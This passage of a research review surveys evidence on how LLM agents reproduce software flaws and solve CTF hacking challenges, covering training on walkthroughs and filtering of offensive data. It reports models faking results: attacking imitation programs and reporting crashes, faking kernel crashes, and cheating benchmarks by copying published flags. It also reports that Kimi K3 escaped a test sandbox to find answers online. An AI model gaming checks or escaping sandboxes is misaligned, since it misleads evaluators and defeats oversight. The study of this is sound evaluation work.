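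The team also tested CVE-Genie with parts of the public record removed, using 15 flaws that it reproduced reliably with full information. It reproduced 11 without the published advice (including any PoC), 10 without the repair, and 9 with only the CVE description. The team deliberately chose easy cases, so the results are better evidence of the effect of losing information than of how often a description is enough.

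The team's separate case study of a single flaw shows how the system makes up for missing information. The flaw crashes a Python library when the input is too deeply nested. When the team withheld the PoC, the system inferred the exploit from a test that the developers had added with their fix. When it had only the description, it had to study the code and guess. Its first attempt failed, but its second worked, using an input unlike the published one. The two attempts cost $4.50 in total.

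In the full set, a PoC helped but was far from essential. Among the 25 most common types of flaw, CVE-Genie reproduced 56% of those with a PoC and 43% of those without. The paper also states that 54% of all its successes had no PoC, which is hard to reconcile with those counts, so the true advantage may be smaller. The system's organisation mattered more. A single copy of o3 with the same public text and tools, but without the division of labour or the critics, reproduced none of the 15 easy flaws.

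Reported success rates have since varied widely. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction*, reached 82.9% on one collection of flaws and 54.3% on another, using a system that separates choosing an attack from fixing errors in the attack's code. Costs are low. In *NICE* (2026), an attempt cost $0.73 and took 62 minutes on average, whether or not it worked.

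### Working from the repair alone

A patch shows which lines of code were wrong, often before anyone has published an exploit. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model can do with that information. They used 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that people had already exploited for a Google reward programme. They gave GPT-5.1 Codex Max the patch and a copy of the vulnerable kernel that an ordinary program had prepared, but no internet access.

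The model reproduced 56 of the 100 flaws in one run, and 64 after the team retried the failed attempts. Attempts averaged 19 minutes and $4. The model succeeded on 59% of flaws repaired before its training data ended and 52% of those repaired later, a difference that chance could easily produce. It was evidently doing more than recalling published exploits.

The developers' explanation of the repair helped the model. When the team removed the commit messages and left only the changed code, the model's success rate fell from 56% to 39%. This result gives some support to Tarreau, the Linux developer who now trims such messages, though trimming a message removes less than deleting it. The practice also has limits, since the model still reproduced more than a third of the flaws from the code alone.

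The model succeeded 29% of the time on flaws that depend on two operations happening at almost the same moment, compared with 64% for the others. The team also examined 13 flaws that the model never reproduced but a human had fully described in public. Three failed because of the test environment and two because the timing was too tight. In the other eight, the model had misunderstood the cause. In one of those, the model tried to corrupt the kind of object in memory that the repair mentioned, while the human's exploit corrupted a related object that neither the code change nor the message named.

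### Models that reproduce an imitation

Flaws in firmware, the built-in software of devices such as routers and cameras, are much harder to reproduce, because the tester has to find the right file, unpack it and run it without the device it was made for. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 30 firmware flaws, giving them only the CVE numbers and three tries at each flaw. Of the 150 pairs of model and flaw, eight (5.3%) ended in a real reproduction.

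The team had chosen flaws with plenty of public information, so missing text can't explain most of the failures. The models scored an average of 13.9 out of 15 for gathering the facts, but 3.7 out of 20 for getting the device's software to run. Some failures came from a lack of persistence. For one Xiaomi flaw, the manufacturer's website still offered the firmware, but in 14 of 15 runs the model assumed it was unavailable and never checked. GLM-5.2, the best of the five models, had five of the eight successes, which the team credits to its persistence in looking for files and its better fallback plans. Stronger models have appeared since, so the 5.3% success rate is a poor guide to what the best systems can do now.

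In 45.3% of the runs, the model wrote a small program with the same kind of flaw and attacked that instead of the real device. The reports were often coherent, with genuine crashes, but the crashes had nothing to do with the device. CVE-Genie's developers saw the same behavior and instructed its critic agents to catch it.

Such substitutions make published success rates hard to trust unless somebody checks them. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) examined the software behind other papers on automatic reproduction. Only 11 of 18 systems completed their intended task, even after minor repairs. The built-in checks for success recognised 60% of genuine successes and correctly rejected 45% of false ones. The kernel result is more reliable because Pu's team inspected every success in its main run by hand and counted four attempts to fake a crash as failures. Ullah's team analysed a sample of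 50 successes, which supports the 51% figure but leaves more room for error.

### Tacit, unrecorded or lost

Other publications already contained much of what the reports lacked. When Mu and colleagues traced a failure to the trigger method, they recovered the method in 68 of 74 cases by reading reports of similar flaws. In 52 of those cases, the similar flaw was in different software. The same approach repaired 31 of 38 faulty or missing PoCs. In Collins's terms, these gaps were relational, because the author could have filled them in a sentence and another author had done so. A model trained on many such reports should be able to fill them, and the 37 details that a chatbot supplied to Dang's researchers suggest that it can.

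Other details were in no report, and people found them by trial and error. Installation options and operating systems mostly fell into this group. The process is slow because a failed attempt often gives no hint about what was wrong. Suppose an analyst is choosing among four operating systems, five ways of compiling the program and six ways of using the PoC. If each choice could be checked separately, 15 attempts would cover everything. If the program only crashes when all three are right, there are 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 combinations. An expert saves time by guessing well, but a machine that guesses less well can still succeed if each attempt takes little time and computing power.

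Guessing well is the best candidate for tacit knowledge in these studies, and 30 of the 43 professionals said they relied on it. Some of it can be put into words. After their 3,600 hours, Mu's team recommended checking the trigger method first, then the installation options, the PoC, the configuration and the operating system. A beginner could follow that list, but it wouldn't help with the eight kernel flaws whose cause the model misunderstood. A human later explained each of those in writing, so that knowledge could also be put into words, but the model couldn't work out the cause without the explanation.

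Some written know-how is lost to researchers because it needs an old version of a program or library that they can no longer find. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), which describes building practice environments for training models, also reports far more candidate flaws than it could reliably reproduce. When a flaw had no public PoC, its developers reconstructed one from advisories, source code history and tests. Lost software hinders researchers and anyone who builds practice machines, but it hardly protects a company that still runs the old version, since an attacker can find the program on the company's own server.

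Reproducing reported flaws also adds to the public record. Mu's team published its 368 cases, filling in the missing details and including files that recreate the right environment. Ullah's team released the code for CVE-Genie, the flaws it reproduced and full logs of what its agents did, and future models can train on all of it.

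## Whether models can use the hacking knowledge they have read

A model can learn a technique from a walkthrough and still fail to apply it where it would work. Ji and colleagues tested for this problem with CTFKnow, a set of questions based on 1,084 CTF walkthroughs selected from more than 10,000 from five years of large competitions.

### Turning walkthroughs into questions

The team used GPT-4 to extract up to two pieces of knowledge from each walkthrough, each consisting of a situation, a method and an example. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek compared the pieces with the walkthroughs and rejected those that didn't fully match, leaving 2,013 of the 2,078. GPT-4 then turned each piece into a multiple-choice question, and the team made an open-ended version by removing the options. A final check left 1,996 questions of each type. Two of the researchers inspected a sample of 323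 and found slight mistakes in two.

One question describes a server that reveals only whether a command succeeded or failed. In the multiple-choice version, the model has to pick which of four commands would show whether certain files exist. In the open version, it has to write such a command itself.

The team tested five models, none newer than 2024, and five undergraduate CTF players, who answered a sample of the questions.

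| Who answered | Multiple choice | Open questions | Open score as a share of multiple-choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 50.7% | 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.9% | 51.9% | 60% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.5% | 36.8% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.2% | 35.4% | 45% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 79.2% | 30.4% | 38% |
| Students | 63.3% | 32.7% | 52% |

### What the drop means

GPT-4o scored 37 points lower without the multiple-choice options. Lucky guesses explain only about 4 of those points. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest from four options scores k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 87.8% means it knows about 84%. Options also help a model that isn't guessing blindly, because they can prompt recall or let it rule out wrong answers.

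The students also lost nearly half their score. They had two hours for 120 questions, so they could probably have done better with more time. Recognising an answer is easier than producing one in any subject, so the drop doesn't indicate a weakness specific to language models or to hacking.

Grading may have widened the gap, because an open question can have several good answers and the grader, GPT-4 Turbo, accepted only those that had the same effect as the reference answer without any changes. When a different model regraded GPT-4 Turbo's own answers, the score rose slightly, from 51.9% to 55.3%.

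The drop also can't show that walkthroughs leave out tacit knowledge, because every correct answer in CTFKnow came from a walkthrough.

Multiple-choice exams are a poor way to compare models. Llama 3 was about one point behind GPT-4o when given answer options and 14 points behind without them. GPT-4o answered nearly 80% of the open questions drawn from the easiest challenges, but only about 45% of those from the hardest. *CAIBench*, a collection of more than 10,000 security tests, found that a model's security knowledge did not translate into an ability to attack or defend, according to *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026).

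Ji and colleagues contrast the open scores with earlier studies in which, they say, models solved at most 30% of actual challenges. That figure is only a rough guide, since GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 tasks in the original test on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level challenges, while an early system solved 4% of the harder NYU CTF Bench. The questions and challenges also came from different collections, so a model might have known less about the challenges it failed.

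Many logs of the failed attempts show models running into practical obstacles. Some models wrote scripts that needed missing software libraries, then could not fix the errors they got when trying to install them. Others had everything installed and a complete script, but failed to debug it. In one challenge, the model correctly worked out that it had to factorise a large number, then tried one algorithm after another until time ran out, although it could have looked the number up in an online database.

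### Adding text and tools

Ji and colleagues then built CTFAgent, which gives GPT-4 Turbo both written knowledge and better tools. Its library consists of the knowledge pieces behind CTFKnow. When the model opens a challenge's code, CTFAgent searches the library for similar code and returns the two closest matches. When the model proposes an attack, CTFAgent searches again for advice on carrying it out.

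The team added a better decompiler, which turns a compiled program back into readable code, and a tool for exchanging messages with a server line by line. It also wrote short hints about common mistakes, such as a reminder to look at the decompiled code before rushing into analysis.

| Set-up | InterCode-CTF: flaw identified (of 100) | InterCode-CTF: solved (of 100) | NYU CTF Bench: solved (of 200) |
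|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 48 | 39 | 8 |
| CTFAgent with the library only | 69 | 61 | 8 |
| CTFAgent with the tools only | 76 | 59 | 13 |
| CTFAgent with both | 82 | 73 | 18 |

CTFAgent raised the number of InterCode-CTF tasks solved from 39 to 73. The earlier systems differed in other ways too, so the fairest comparisons are between versions of CTFAgent. Without the library it solved 14 fewer tasks, and without the tools 12 fewer. On NYU CTF Bench, the version with only the library did no better than the earlier system, but adding the library to the version with only the tools raised the number solved from 13 to 18. On hard challenges, text was evidently little help to a model without the tools to act on it.

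When the model already had the library, adding the tools let it identify the flaw in 13 more InterCode-CTF tasks and solve 12 more, so the improvement came almost entirely from finding flaws. These results seem to contradict the team's conclusion that the tools mainly help the model exploit a flaw it has already found. When the model already had the tools, adding the library let it identify the flaw in only six more tasks but solve 14 more. The written knowledge therefore seems to have helped the model finish attacks, which is where we would expect an execution gap to appear. Each version ran only once per task, so differences of a few tasks could be chance.

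The model had probably already learned most of what was in the library. GPT-4 Turbo had correctly answered 86% of the multiple-choice questions based on the same pieces of knowledge. The library may have helped mostly by supplying methods the model had already learned when they were needed.

Some of the gain could also come from looking up answers, if the library contained walkthroughs of the test's own challenges. That is less likely in the picoCTF 2024 competition, where CTFAgent solved 19 challenges and ranked in the top 23.6% of nearly 7,000 teams.

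This experiment does not cleanly separate text from tools, because it counts hints for common mistakes as tools even though they are written advice. An experienced colleague might give such advice, and a walkthrough would probably omit it.

When CTFAgent failed on InterCode-CTF, it had usually run out of its 30 rounds. After its first approach failed, it sometimes wrote about the significance of CTF competitions instead of trying another approach. Part of the reason may be that walkthroughs seldom show an author recovering from a dead end. But models of that time often strayed from the task in other kinds of long tasks too.

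Newer models can also make good use of a written attack, though they often fail even with one. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) describes a test in which models had to build exploits for known flaws in operating-system kernels. Given a proof of concept (PoC), they succeeded in 113 of 495 attempts (22.8%), compared with 37 (7.5%) without one. The test required a specific effect, such as reading memory at a random address, so the models had to adapt the PoC rather than copy it.

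### Getting more from the same model

Before Ji and colleagues published CTFAgent, another team had scored higher on InterCode-CTF without a library of walkthroughs. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues describe the work in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024). Their agent solved 81 of 85 tasks (95%), with up to five attempts at each. The team excluded another 15 tasks, mostly because they needed web pages that no longer existed. GPT-4o handled most of the steps, writing down its reasoning before each command, and OpenAI's o1-preview drew up a plan partway through.

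In the original set-up, GPT-4o solved only 43 of the same 85 tasks, even with ten attempts at each. In the new set-up, it solved 78 without a plan from o1-preview. Its training was the same in both cases, so gaps in its training data can't explain why it originally failed the other 35. The new set-up let it see the full history of its session, gave it 30 turns instead of ten, and had more software installed.

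Several changes contributed to the improvement. The full system solved four fewer tasks when the team cut the limit back to ten turns, three fewer without the extra software, and eight fewer without a feature that made the model give its commands in a fixed format. On these fairly easy challenges, much of the execution gap came from how researchers had connected the model to the computer.

A stronger model can also do more with the same help. When Ji and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with o1-preview in CTFAgent, the agent solved 11 of the 27 remaining InterCode-CTF tasks.

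Scores on harder challenges have since risen steeply. Cybench has 40 professional-level challenges from four competitions. *CT0* (2026) reports that the best systems' success rate on a subset of 33 rose from under 20% to over 80% within two years. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 27 of the 33, with three attempts and a budget of up to $40 per challenge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a 100% success rate on a subset of 35.

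Companies have released stronger models since then, and the older tests no longer distinguish between the best ones. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the co-founder of a company that tests defences with AI, who calls the public tests "totally saturated" and "useless". Anthropic reports results for Claude Mythos 5.1 on newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

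The high scores depend partly on generous limits. *CT0* also used a version of Cybench that splits the challenges into 171 guided steps and allows one attempt at each on a small budget. The strongest model in that comparison completed 56.1% of the steps. CTFKnow's published results cover only the 2024 models, so they can't show whether newer models' scores still drop as much when the answer options are removed.

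### When the answer is already public

High scores on old challenges are hard to interpret because many of the solutions are public. A model may have memorised a solution during training or may find one on the web during the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls it "solution contamination" when a model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer. In its own Cybench logs, CAISI found that models had succeeded by looking up flags or walkthroughs in at least 0.3% of cases.

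*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), an audit by the security company Dreadnode, found that shortcuts such as looking up published solutions had inflated the Cybench scores of most of the models it checked, in some cases severely.

Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, measured how web search affects scores on NYU CTF Bench. An agent that solved 12.6% of the challenges without search solved 24.1% with it. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat. In 63 the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in eight it followed a published walkthrough. For one challenge it installed the test's own software package and read the flag from that. The agent had looked these answers up, but the survey of penetration testing by He, Dong and colleagues treats the 71 cases as memorised material.

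A model can search for help during a hacking challenge without cheating. Human players routinely look up techniques during competitions, and real intruders can download published exploits. Looking up an answer is a problem when the score is meant to show how a model would do on a challenge with no public solution.

Memorisation is harder to detect, because recalling an answer leaves no web request in the log. Lee and colleagues told two models to ignore anything they already knew about a challenge and rely only on reasoning. The models solved 35 of 360, compared with 49 without the instruction, a 29% drop. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using legitimate general knowledge, and a model can't reliably ignore what it has learned.

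Turtayev and colleagues tested for memorised flags after an agent based on an older model submitted flags that belonged to other tasks. They asked an agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right. It needed only a turn or two for seven of them, and those tasks may simply have been easy. Even if all nine were memorised, the team's best system solved at least 72 of the other 76 tasks. The test would not detect a model that remembered the method but not the flag.

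Custom-built challenges avoid much of this difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses 95 CTF tasks and developed the advanced ones with two security companies. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the hardest level and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%. Those scores are well below the best results on Cybench, though the tasks may also be harder. They are still much too high for models that could only repeat published solutions. CTF tasks are short and self-contained, unlike attacks on whole networks, real or simulated.

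### Challenges newer than the training data

A model can't have memorised the solution to a challenge that appeared after its training data ended. If it does much worse on such challenges than on older ones, its scores on the older ones probably depended on recall. If it does about as well, it must be applying what it learned from other cases.

Lee and colleagues entered three models in five live competitions in 2025, using two agent programs. The models solved 6.3% of the live challenges and 14.4% of those in NYU CTF Bench, which date from 2017 to 2023. The models may have memorised some of the older challenges, or the live ones may have been harder. The team says it cannot separate these explanations. CTFtime's difficulty ratings were broadly similar for the two sets, but they are crude and apply to whole competitions rather than individual challenges.

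*AICrypto* (2025), a test of cryptography skills, includes 150 CTF challenges, 85 of which had official solutions online. Models tended to do worse on those 85 than on the other 65. Organisers may be more likely to publish solutions to hard challenges, which could hide some benefit from having seen the solutions.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a larger sample of 1,507 real flaws from 188 open-source projects. The models had to reproduce each flaw from a short description and the source code. The table compares flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended.

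| Model | Older flaws reproduced | Newer flaws reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% of 1,419 | 12.5% of 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% of 1,365 | 5.6% of 142 |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 7.7% of 1,394 | 8.0% of 113 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% of 1,365 | 2.8% of 142 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the numbers are too small to rule out a sizeable effect of recall. GPT-5 reproduced nine of the 113 newer flaws, so its true success rate on such flaws could be from about 4% to 15%. The models date from 2025, and a stronger model that succeeded more often would allow a more precise comparison.

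GPT-4.1 also tried the task without a description of the flaw, and reproduced 3.5% of all the flaws and 3.5% of the newer ones (five of 142).

Memorisation probably helps a model less in CyberGym than in a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest, where the flag is a short string that the model can memorise from a single web page. In CyberGym the model has to produce an input that makes the program crash, and for about two-thirds of the flaws the known input is longer than 100 bytes. The training text may describe the flaw without containing that input.

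The kernel experiment by Pu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.1 Codex Max did only slightly worse on newer flaws than on older ones. At the medium setting, its success rate was 48.3% on older flaws and 45.2% on newer ones. With 58 older flaws and 42 newer ones, a three-point difference amounts to one or two flaws.

Newer models are harder to check in this way because their training data ends later, so fewer challenges postdate it. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* had 16 combinations of agent, model and task in which the flaw was newer than the model's training data. Those combinations covered only three different flaws, so the paper gives no separate success rate for them.

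## Training experiments that add or remove hacking material

If a model solves more hacking challenges after training on walkthroughs, the text helps. The text isn't necessary if a model that never saw hacking text solves just as many as one that did. A small team can fine-tune an existing model on extra walkthroughs, but removing a subject from pretraining means training a new model from scratch, which costs far more. Most of the evidence on adding text therefore comes from hacking itself, while the cleanest evidence on removal comes from biology and medicine.

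### Rebuilding the session behind a walkthrough

With Cyber-Zero, Zhuo and colleagues tried to reconstruct the output and failed attempts that walkthroughs leave out, without running the original challenges. When a model wrote a whole session in one go, the session tended to include too little trial and error, so the team divided the work between two copies of DeepSeek-V3-0324.

One copy plays the contestant and gets the challenge description and files, but not the walkthrough or the flag. At each turn it writes out its reasoning and gives one command. The other copy imitates the computer's terminal. It has the walkthrough and the flag, and it makes up plausible output for each command, including error messages. If the contestant keeps making mistakes or sticks with an unproductive approach, the terminal copy adds a short hint, such as a suggestion to look at a file again. The team found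 these hints crucial because the contestant struggled to find flags without them.

The team ran three sessions of up to 40 turns for each of the 6,188 walkthroughs. It kept a session only if the contestant found the correct flag, the format was right and a model judged that the session agreed with the walkthrough. It also dropped sessions too long for its training set-up, which left 9,464 of the original 18,564, or about half.

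None of these commands ran on a real system, so some of the output may contain unnoticed errors. The failures are also invented by DeepSeek's model, and the person who wrote the walkthrough may have made quite different mistakes. That person also had to notice dead ends without knowing the answer, whereas the copy of the model simulating the terminal could recognise them by looking at the walkthrough. Cyber-Zero can recreate the form of a full trajectory, but not the writer's judgement where it left no trace in the walkthrough.

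### Running the challenges for real

CTF-Dojo uses working challenges instead of an imitation terminal. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 658 old challenges from pwn.college, a teaching site that Arizona State University developed. Setting up one challenge by hand can take an expert an hour, so the team had a model write the configuration files. Of the 658 challenges, 650 started and responded correctly in each of three separate runs.

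Models then attempted the challenges, and the team saved the sessions in which they found the flag. To get more successes, the team also added walkthroughs to some prompts. It matched 252 walkthroughs to 150 of the challenges, removed any flags, and told the models to treat the text as inspiration. Before training, it deleted the walkthroughs from the saved sessions, so the solutions appear to have been worked out without help.

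At this stage, six models solved an average of 168 of the 658 challenges without walkthroughs and 217 with them. Only 150 challenges had a walkthrough, and the prompts for the other 508 were the same both times. If all 49 extra solutions came from those 150, reading a walkthrough raised the success rate on them by about 33 percentage points (49 ÷ 150). That is a large effect, but the models still failed many challenges after reading how somebody had solved them.

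This comparison involves no training and, like the library that Ji and colleagues gave their agent, tests what a model can do with text it is given. The benefit ranged from about 23 extra challenges for DeepSeek's model to about 67 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Varying the practice machines also helped. In a separate test, the team changed details such as port numbers and file locations between attempts, and inserted code that did nothing. In four attempts, DeepSeek's model solved 217 challenges with these changes and 156 without them. Some of the improvement probably came from challenges with a faulty set-up, which had a new chance of working on each attempt.

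### How much the extra training helped

Both projects trained versions of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, and tested them on the same 323 challenges. The table shows how many challenges the 32-billion-parameter version solved. It also includes DeepSeek's model, because that model produced the Cyber-Zero sessions and many of those in CTF-Dojo.

| Model | InterCode-CTF (of 91) | NYU CTF Bench (of 192) | Cybench (of 40) | Total (of 323) |
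|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no extra training | 60 | 9 | 2 | 71 |
| Qwen3-32B with 486 CTF-Dojo sessions | 76 | 20 | 7 | 103 |
| Qwen3-32B with 9,464 Cyber-Zero sessions | 75 | 26 | 7 | 108 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 75 | 12 | 11 | 98 |

Cyber-Zero raised the overall success rate from 22.0% to 33.4%, a gain of 11.4 percentage points. CTF-Dojo raised it by 9.9 points. The team kept the Cyber-Zero training data free of walkthroughs from competitions that the tests cover, and removed three overlapping challenges from CTF-Dojo, so the models did not simply learn the answers during this extra training. Qwen3's pretraining data may still have included some of the answers, but that would also have helped the version without the extra training.

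The difference between the two trained models is only five challenges, although one had nearly 20 times as many sessions to learn from. A real session may therefore improve a model more than an imitation one. Results for the 14-billion-parameter version also suggest this. It solved 60.4% of InterCode-CTF before any extra training, 58.2% after training on a tenth of the Cyber-Zero challenges, which should be about 950 sessions, and 71.4% after training on the 486 CTF-Dojo sessions. The two sets also covered different challenges and partly came from different models, so real output may not fully explain the difference.

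### Walkthroughs or the models that expanded them

Cyber-Zero's training data combines material written by people with material added by DeepSeek's model. If the gain came mostly from the model's additions, it would be weak evidence for the value of what people have written.

One of the team's experiments kept the walkthroughs the same and varied the number of sessions per walkthrough. The 14-billion-parameter model solved 5.7% of NYU CTF Bench (about 11 challenges) with one session per walkthrough and 9.9% (about 19) with three. The extra sessions contained no new human writing, so this part of the gain came from the model's different ways of working through the same solutions.

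Another result suggests that the walkthroughs helped. On NYU CTF Bench, the trained Qwen3 solved more than twice as many challenges as the DeepSeek model that produced its training sessions. A model that only copied DeepSeek's usual performance would be unlikely to do that. The walkthroughs let DeepSeek, in the role of contestant, finish challenges it would otherwise have failed, and Qwen3 learned from those successes. But keeping only successful sessions can also make a student model better than its teacher, because it removes most of the teacher's bad habits from the training data. The CTF-Dojo model also beat the DeepSeek model on this test, although fewer than a quarter of its practice challenges had walkthroughs.

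Comparing results with and without walkthroughs gives a rough idea of how much CTF-Dojo depended on them. DeepSeek's model solved about 200 of the 658 practice challenges without walkthroughs and 223 with them. Qwen3-Coder, which produced the rest of the training sessions, went from about 157 to 214. So walkthroughs accounted for perhaps a tenth of what DeepSeek's model solved and a quarter of what Qwen3-Coder solved. The models could probably have produced most of the CTF-Dojo sessions without a walkthrough in the prompt, yet training on those sessions improved models nearly as much as Cyber-Zero did.

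Some of the improvement has little to do with hacking knowledge. Cyber-Zero also trained a seven-billion-parameter model that another group had specialised for software engineering. The model solved none of the 323 challenges before this training, mainly because it failed to follow instructions, and 16.7% afterwards. It must have learned, among other things, how to use the test's commands and reply in the right format.

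The walkthroughs and the models that expanded them both seem to have contributed, with the models probably contributing more in CTF-Dojo than in Cyber-Zero. Nobody can fully separate the two contributions, because DeepSeek's and Alibaba's pretraining data very likely included public walkthroughs, so part of what their models add to one walkthrough probably comes from others. A fairer test would train one student model on sessions produced with walkthroughs and another on the same number produced without them, using the same teacher model and challenges.

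### Walkthroughs followed by practice

Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo trained models to imitate successful sessions. *Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combined walkthroughs with reinforcement learning. It started with more than 500 public walkthroughs of practice machines. A program extracted the commands and their output, a model wrote a plausible thought to go before each command, and people proofread the results, producing about 14,000 steps.

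In the first stage of training, the model saw a session up to some point and proposed the next thought and command. It earned most of its reward by matching the expert's command, with a smaller amount for a partial match. In the second stage, it practised on live InterCode-CTF challenges, earning 1 point for finding the flag and 0.1 for a valid command that ran successfully, and losing 0.1 for a failed command.

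The first stage rewards commands that resemble the expert's, so a command that would have worked but looks different receives almost no reward. In the second stage, any command that runs is acceptable, and the large reward depends on reaching the flag.

The team tested each stage separately on an eight-billion-parameter model, allowing three attempts per task. AutoPenBench is a set of 33 break-in tasks ranging from simple exercises to known real vulnerabilities.

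| Extra training | AutoPenBench (of 33) | Cybench (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Imitating the walkthroughs | 1 | 3 |
| Rewards for matching the walkthroughs | 3 | 5 |
| Live practice only | 3 | 4 |
| Rewards for matching, then live practice | 8 | 6 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the two stages reinforce each other. The AutoPenBench results fit that view, since either stage alone raised the number of tasks solved from one to three, and both together raised it to eight. On Cybench, however, the stages alone added two tasks and one task, and together they added three, as we would expect if they didn't interact. With so few tasks, the difference between three and eight on AutoPenBench could be chance, though the improvement from one to eight is harder to attribute to chance.

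If the pattern is real, it supports the view that walkthroughs get the model started and practice fills in the rest, so text matters but is not enough on its own.

Kong and colleagues' model did not improve when trained simply to imitate the walkthroughs, although imitation worked well for Cyber-Zero, where the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 went from solving about 43 challenges to 75. A likely reason is that Cyber-Zero's sessions include mistakes and recoveries, while a cleaned-up walkthrough shows only correct steps, so a model trained on it has no example to follow after its first error. The projects also differed in that Kong and colleagues started from a model that its developer had already trained to reason at length, and they adjusted only a small set of added parameters.

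Other teams have had more success with imitation. In their survey, He and colleagues describe Cipher, a seven-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned on 300 walkthroughs from the practice site Hack The Box and that matched a general 70-billion-parameter model. They also list xOffense, a team of agents built on a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, which scored 72.7% on AutoPenBench, three times the score of Pentest-R1. xOffense uses a larger model and divides the work among agents, which probably explains much of the difference, so the scores aren't evidence that one kind of training is better.

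According to the survey, the field is moving from imitation towards rewards, and CTF challenges are now used for training as well as testing. Pen-Strategist, a system from 2026, uses rewards to train a model to choose a strategy, and reportedly completes 47.5% more tasks on average. Choosing a strategy is a promising skill to practise, because deciding what to try next is the part of hacking that walkthroughs explain least well.

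### A company removes hacking material

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has reported a rare comparison of a leading model trained with and without hacking material. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks before releasing the model in October 2026. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model's parameters and said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models could do.

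The company tested the models on exploiting real software flaws. The released Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of the tasks. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The improvement from K3 was therefore 57.2 points with the hacking material and 47.7 points without it:

47.7 ÷ 57.2 ≈ 83%

Removing the hacking material left about five-sixths of the improvement intact. The material looks more important if we count failures, because removing it doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% of the tasks to 19% in the released model.

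Both calculations may rest on very few tasks. Constantin also gives Moonshot's figure for a rival model from DeepSeek, 85.7%. All four percentages match whole numbers out of 21 (7, 17, 18 and 19), so the test could have 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If it has 21, the removal lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score by two tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce. Moonshot has not published the test, so outsiders can't check the number of tasks or how it judged success. Kimi K3 had also drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test sandbox to find a benchmark's answers online, so it would help to see the logs.

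Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show that a model can learn to hack without reading about it. The launch post on the Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3. The removal could therefore affect only the material Moonshot used after K3 was finished, in reinforcement learning and any accompanying mid-training. K3.1 Pro still started with whatever K3 had learned from the web during pretraining, which probably included a great many exploits and walkthroughs.

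K3 solved only a third of the tasks, so that earlier reading was not enough. Something in the later training made the model much better at exploiting flaws, and most of it was not material that Moonshot classified as hacking. A likely source is the post-training described in the launch post. Moonshot greatly increased the computing power for this stage and used reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects, including long coding tasks. A model that learns to debug large programs and persist through failed attempts should also get better at building exploits, particularly if it already knows how the flaws work.

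The meaning of the Kimi comparison also depends heavily on how broadly Moonshot defined cyberattack material. An exercise in which the model finds out why a program crashes on strange input could count as ordinary debugging, yet it teaches a central part of exploit development. The comparison suggests that a model with ordinary web pretraining doesn't need much dedicated hacking material late in its training. It doesn't show how the same model would perform if its pretraining had included no such material.

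### Removing a subject before a model learns it

There is a cleaner experiment in biology. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material related to biological weapons filtered out. Their filter searched each document for terms from a list. If it found two or more, it either removed the document or passed it to a small classifier. The strictest version removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The team designed it to remove too much rather than too little.

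The filtered models did no better than chance on biology questions when they had to judge each possible answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall. When the team tried to teach them the missing subject with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, they were more than ten times as resistant as models whose knowledge the team had suppressed after training.

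That is about eight times as many tokens as the whole collection of offensive tutorials and walkthroughs that Suryanto and colleagues assembled for RedSage. Hacking skill seems to need far less training data. Training on CTF-Dojo's 486 sessions, which contain at most 16 million tokens, raised the number of challenges Qwen3-32B solved from 71 to 103. The comparison is loose, because biology exams and hacking challenges measure different things. The obvious explanation is that nobody had filtered Qwen3's pretraining data, and a small amount of training was enough to bring out what the model already knew.

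When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well, so filtering did not stop them from using information they were given. This weakness matters more for hacking than for a biology exam, because a hacking agent often has a web browser, and public exploits remain online even if a developer removes them from its training data.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content by hiding individual tokens that a classifier judged to be medical and keeping the rest of each document. Filtering whole documents means either losing a useful page or keeping a harmful sentence. It can also miss a subject that appears only in passing. As an example, they cite GPT-2, an earlier model that picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages.

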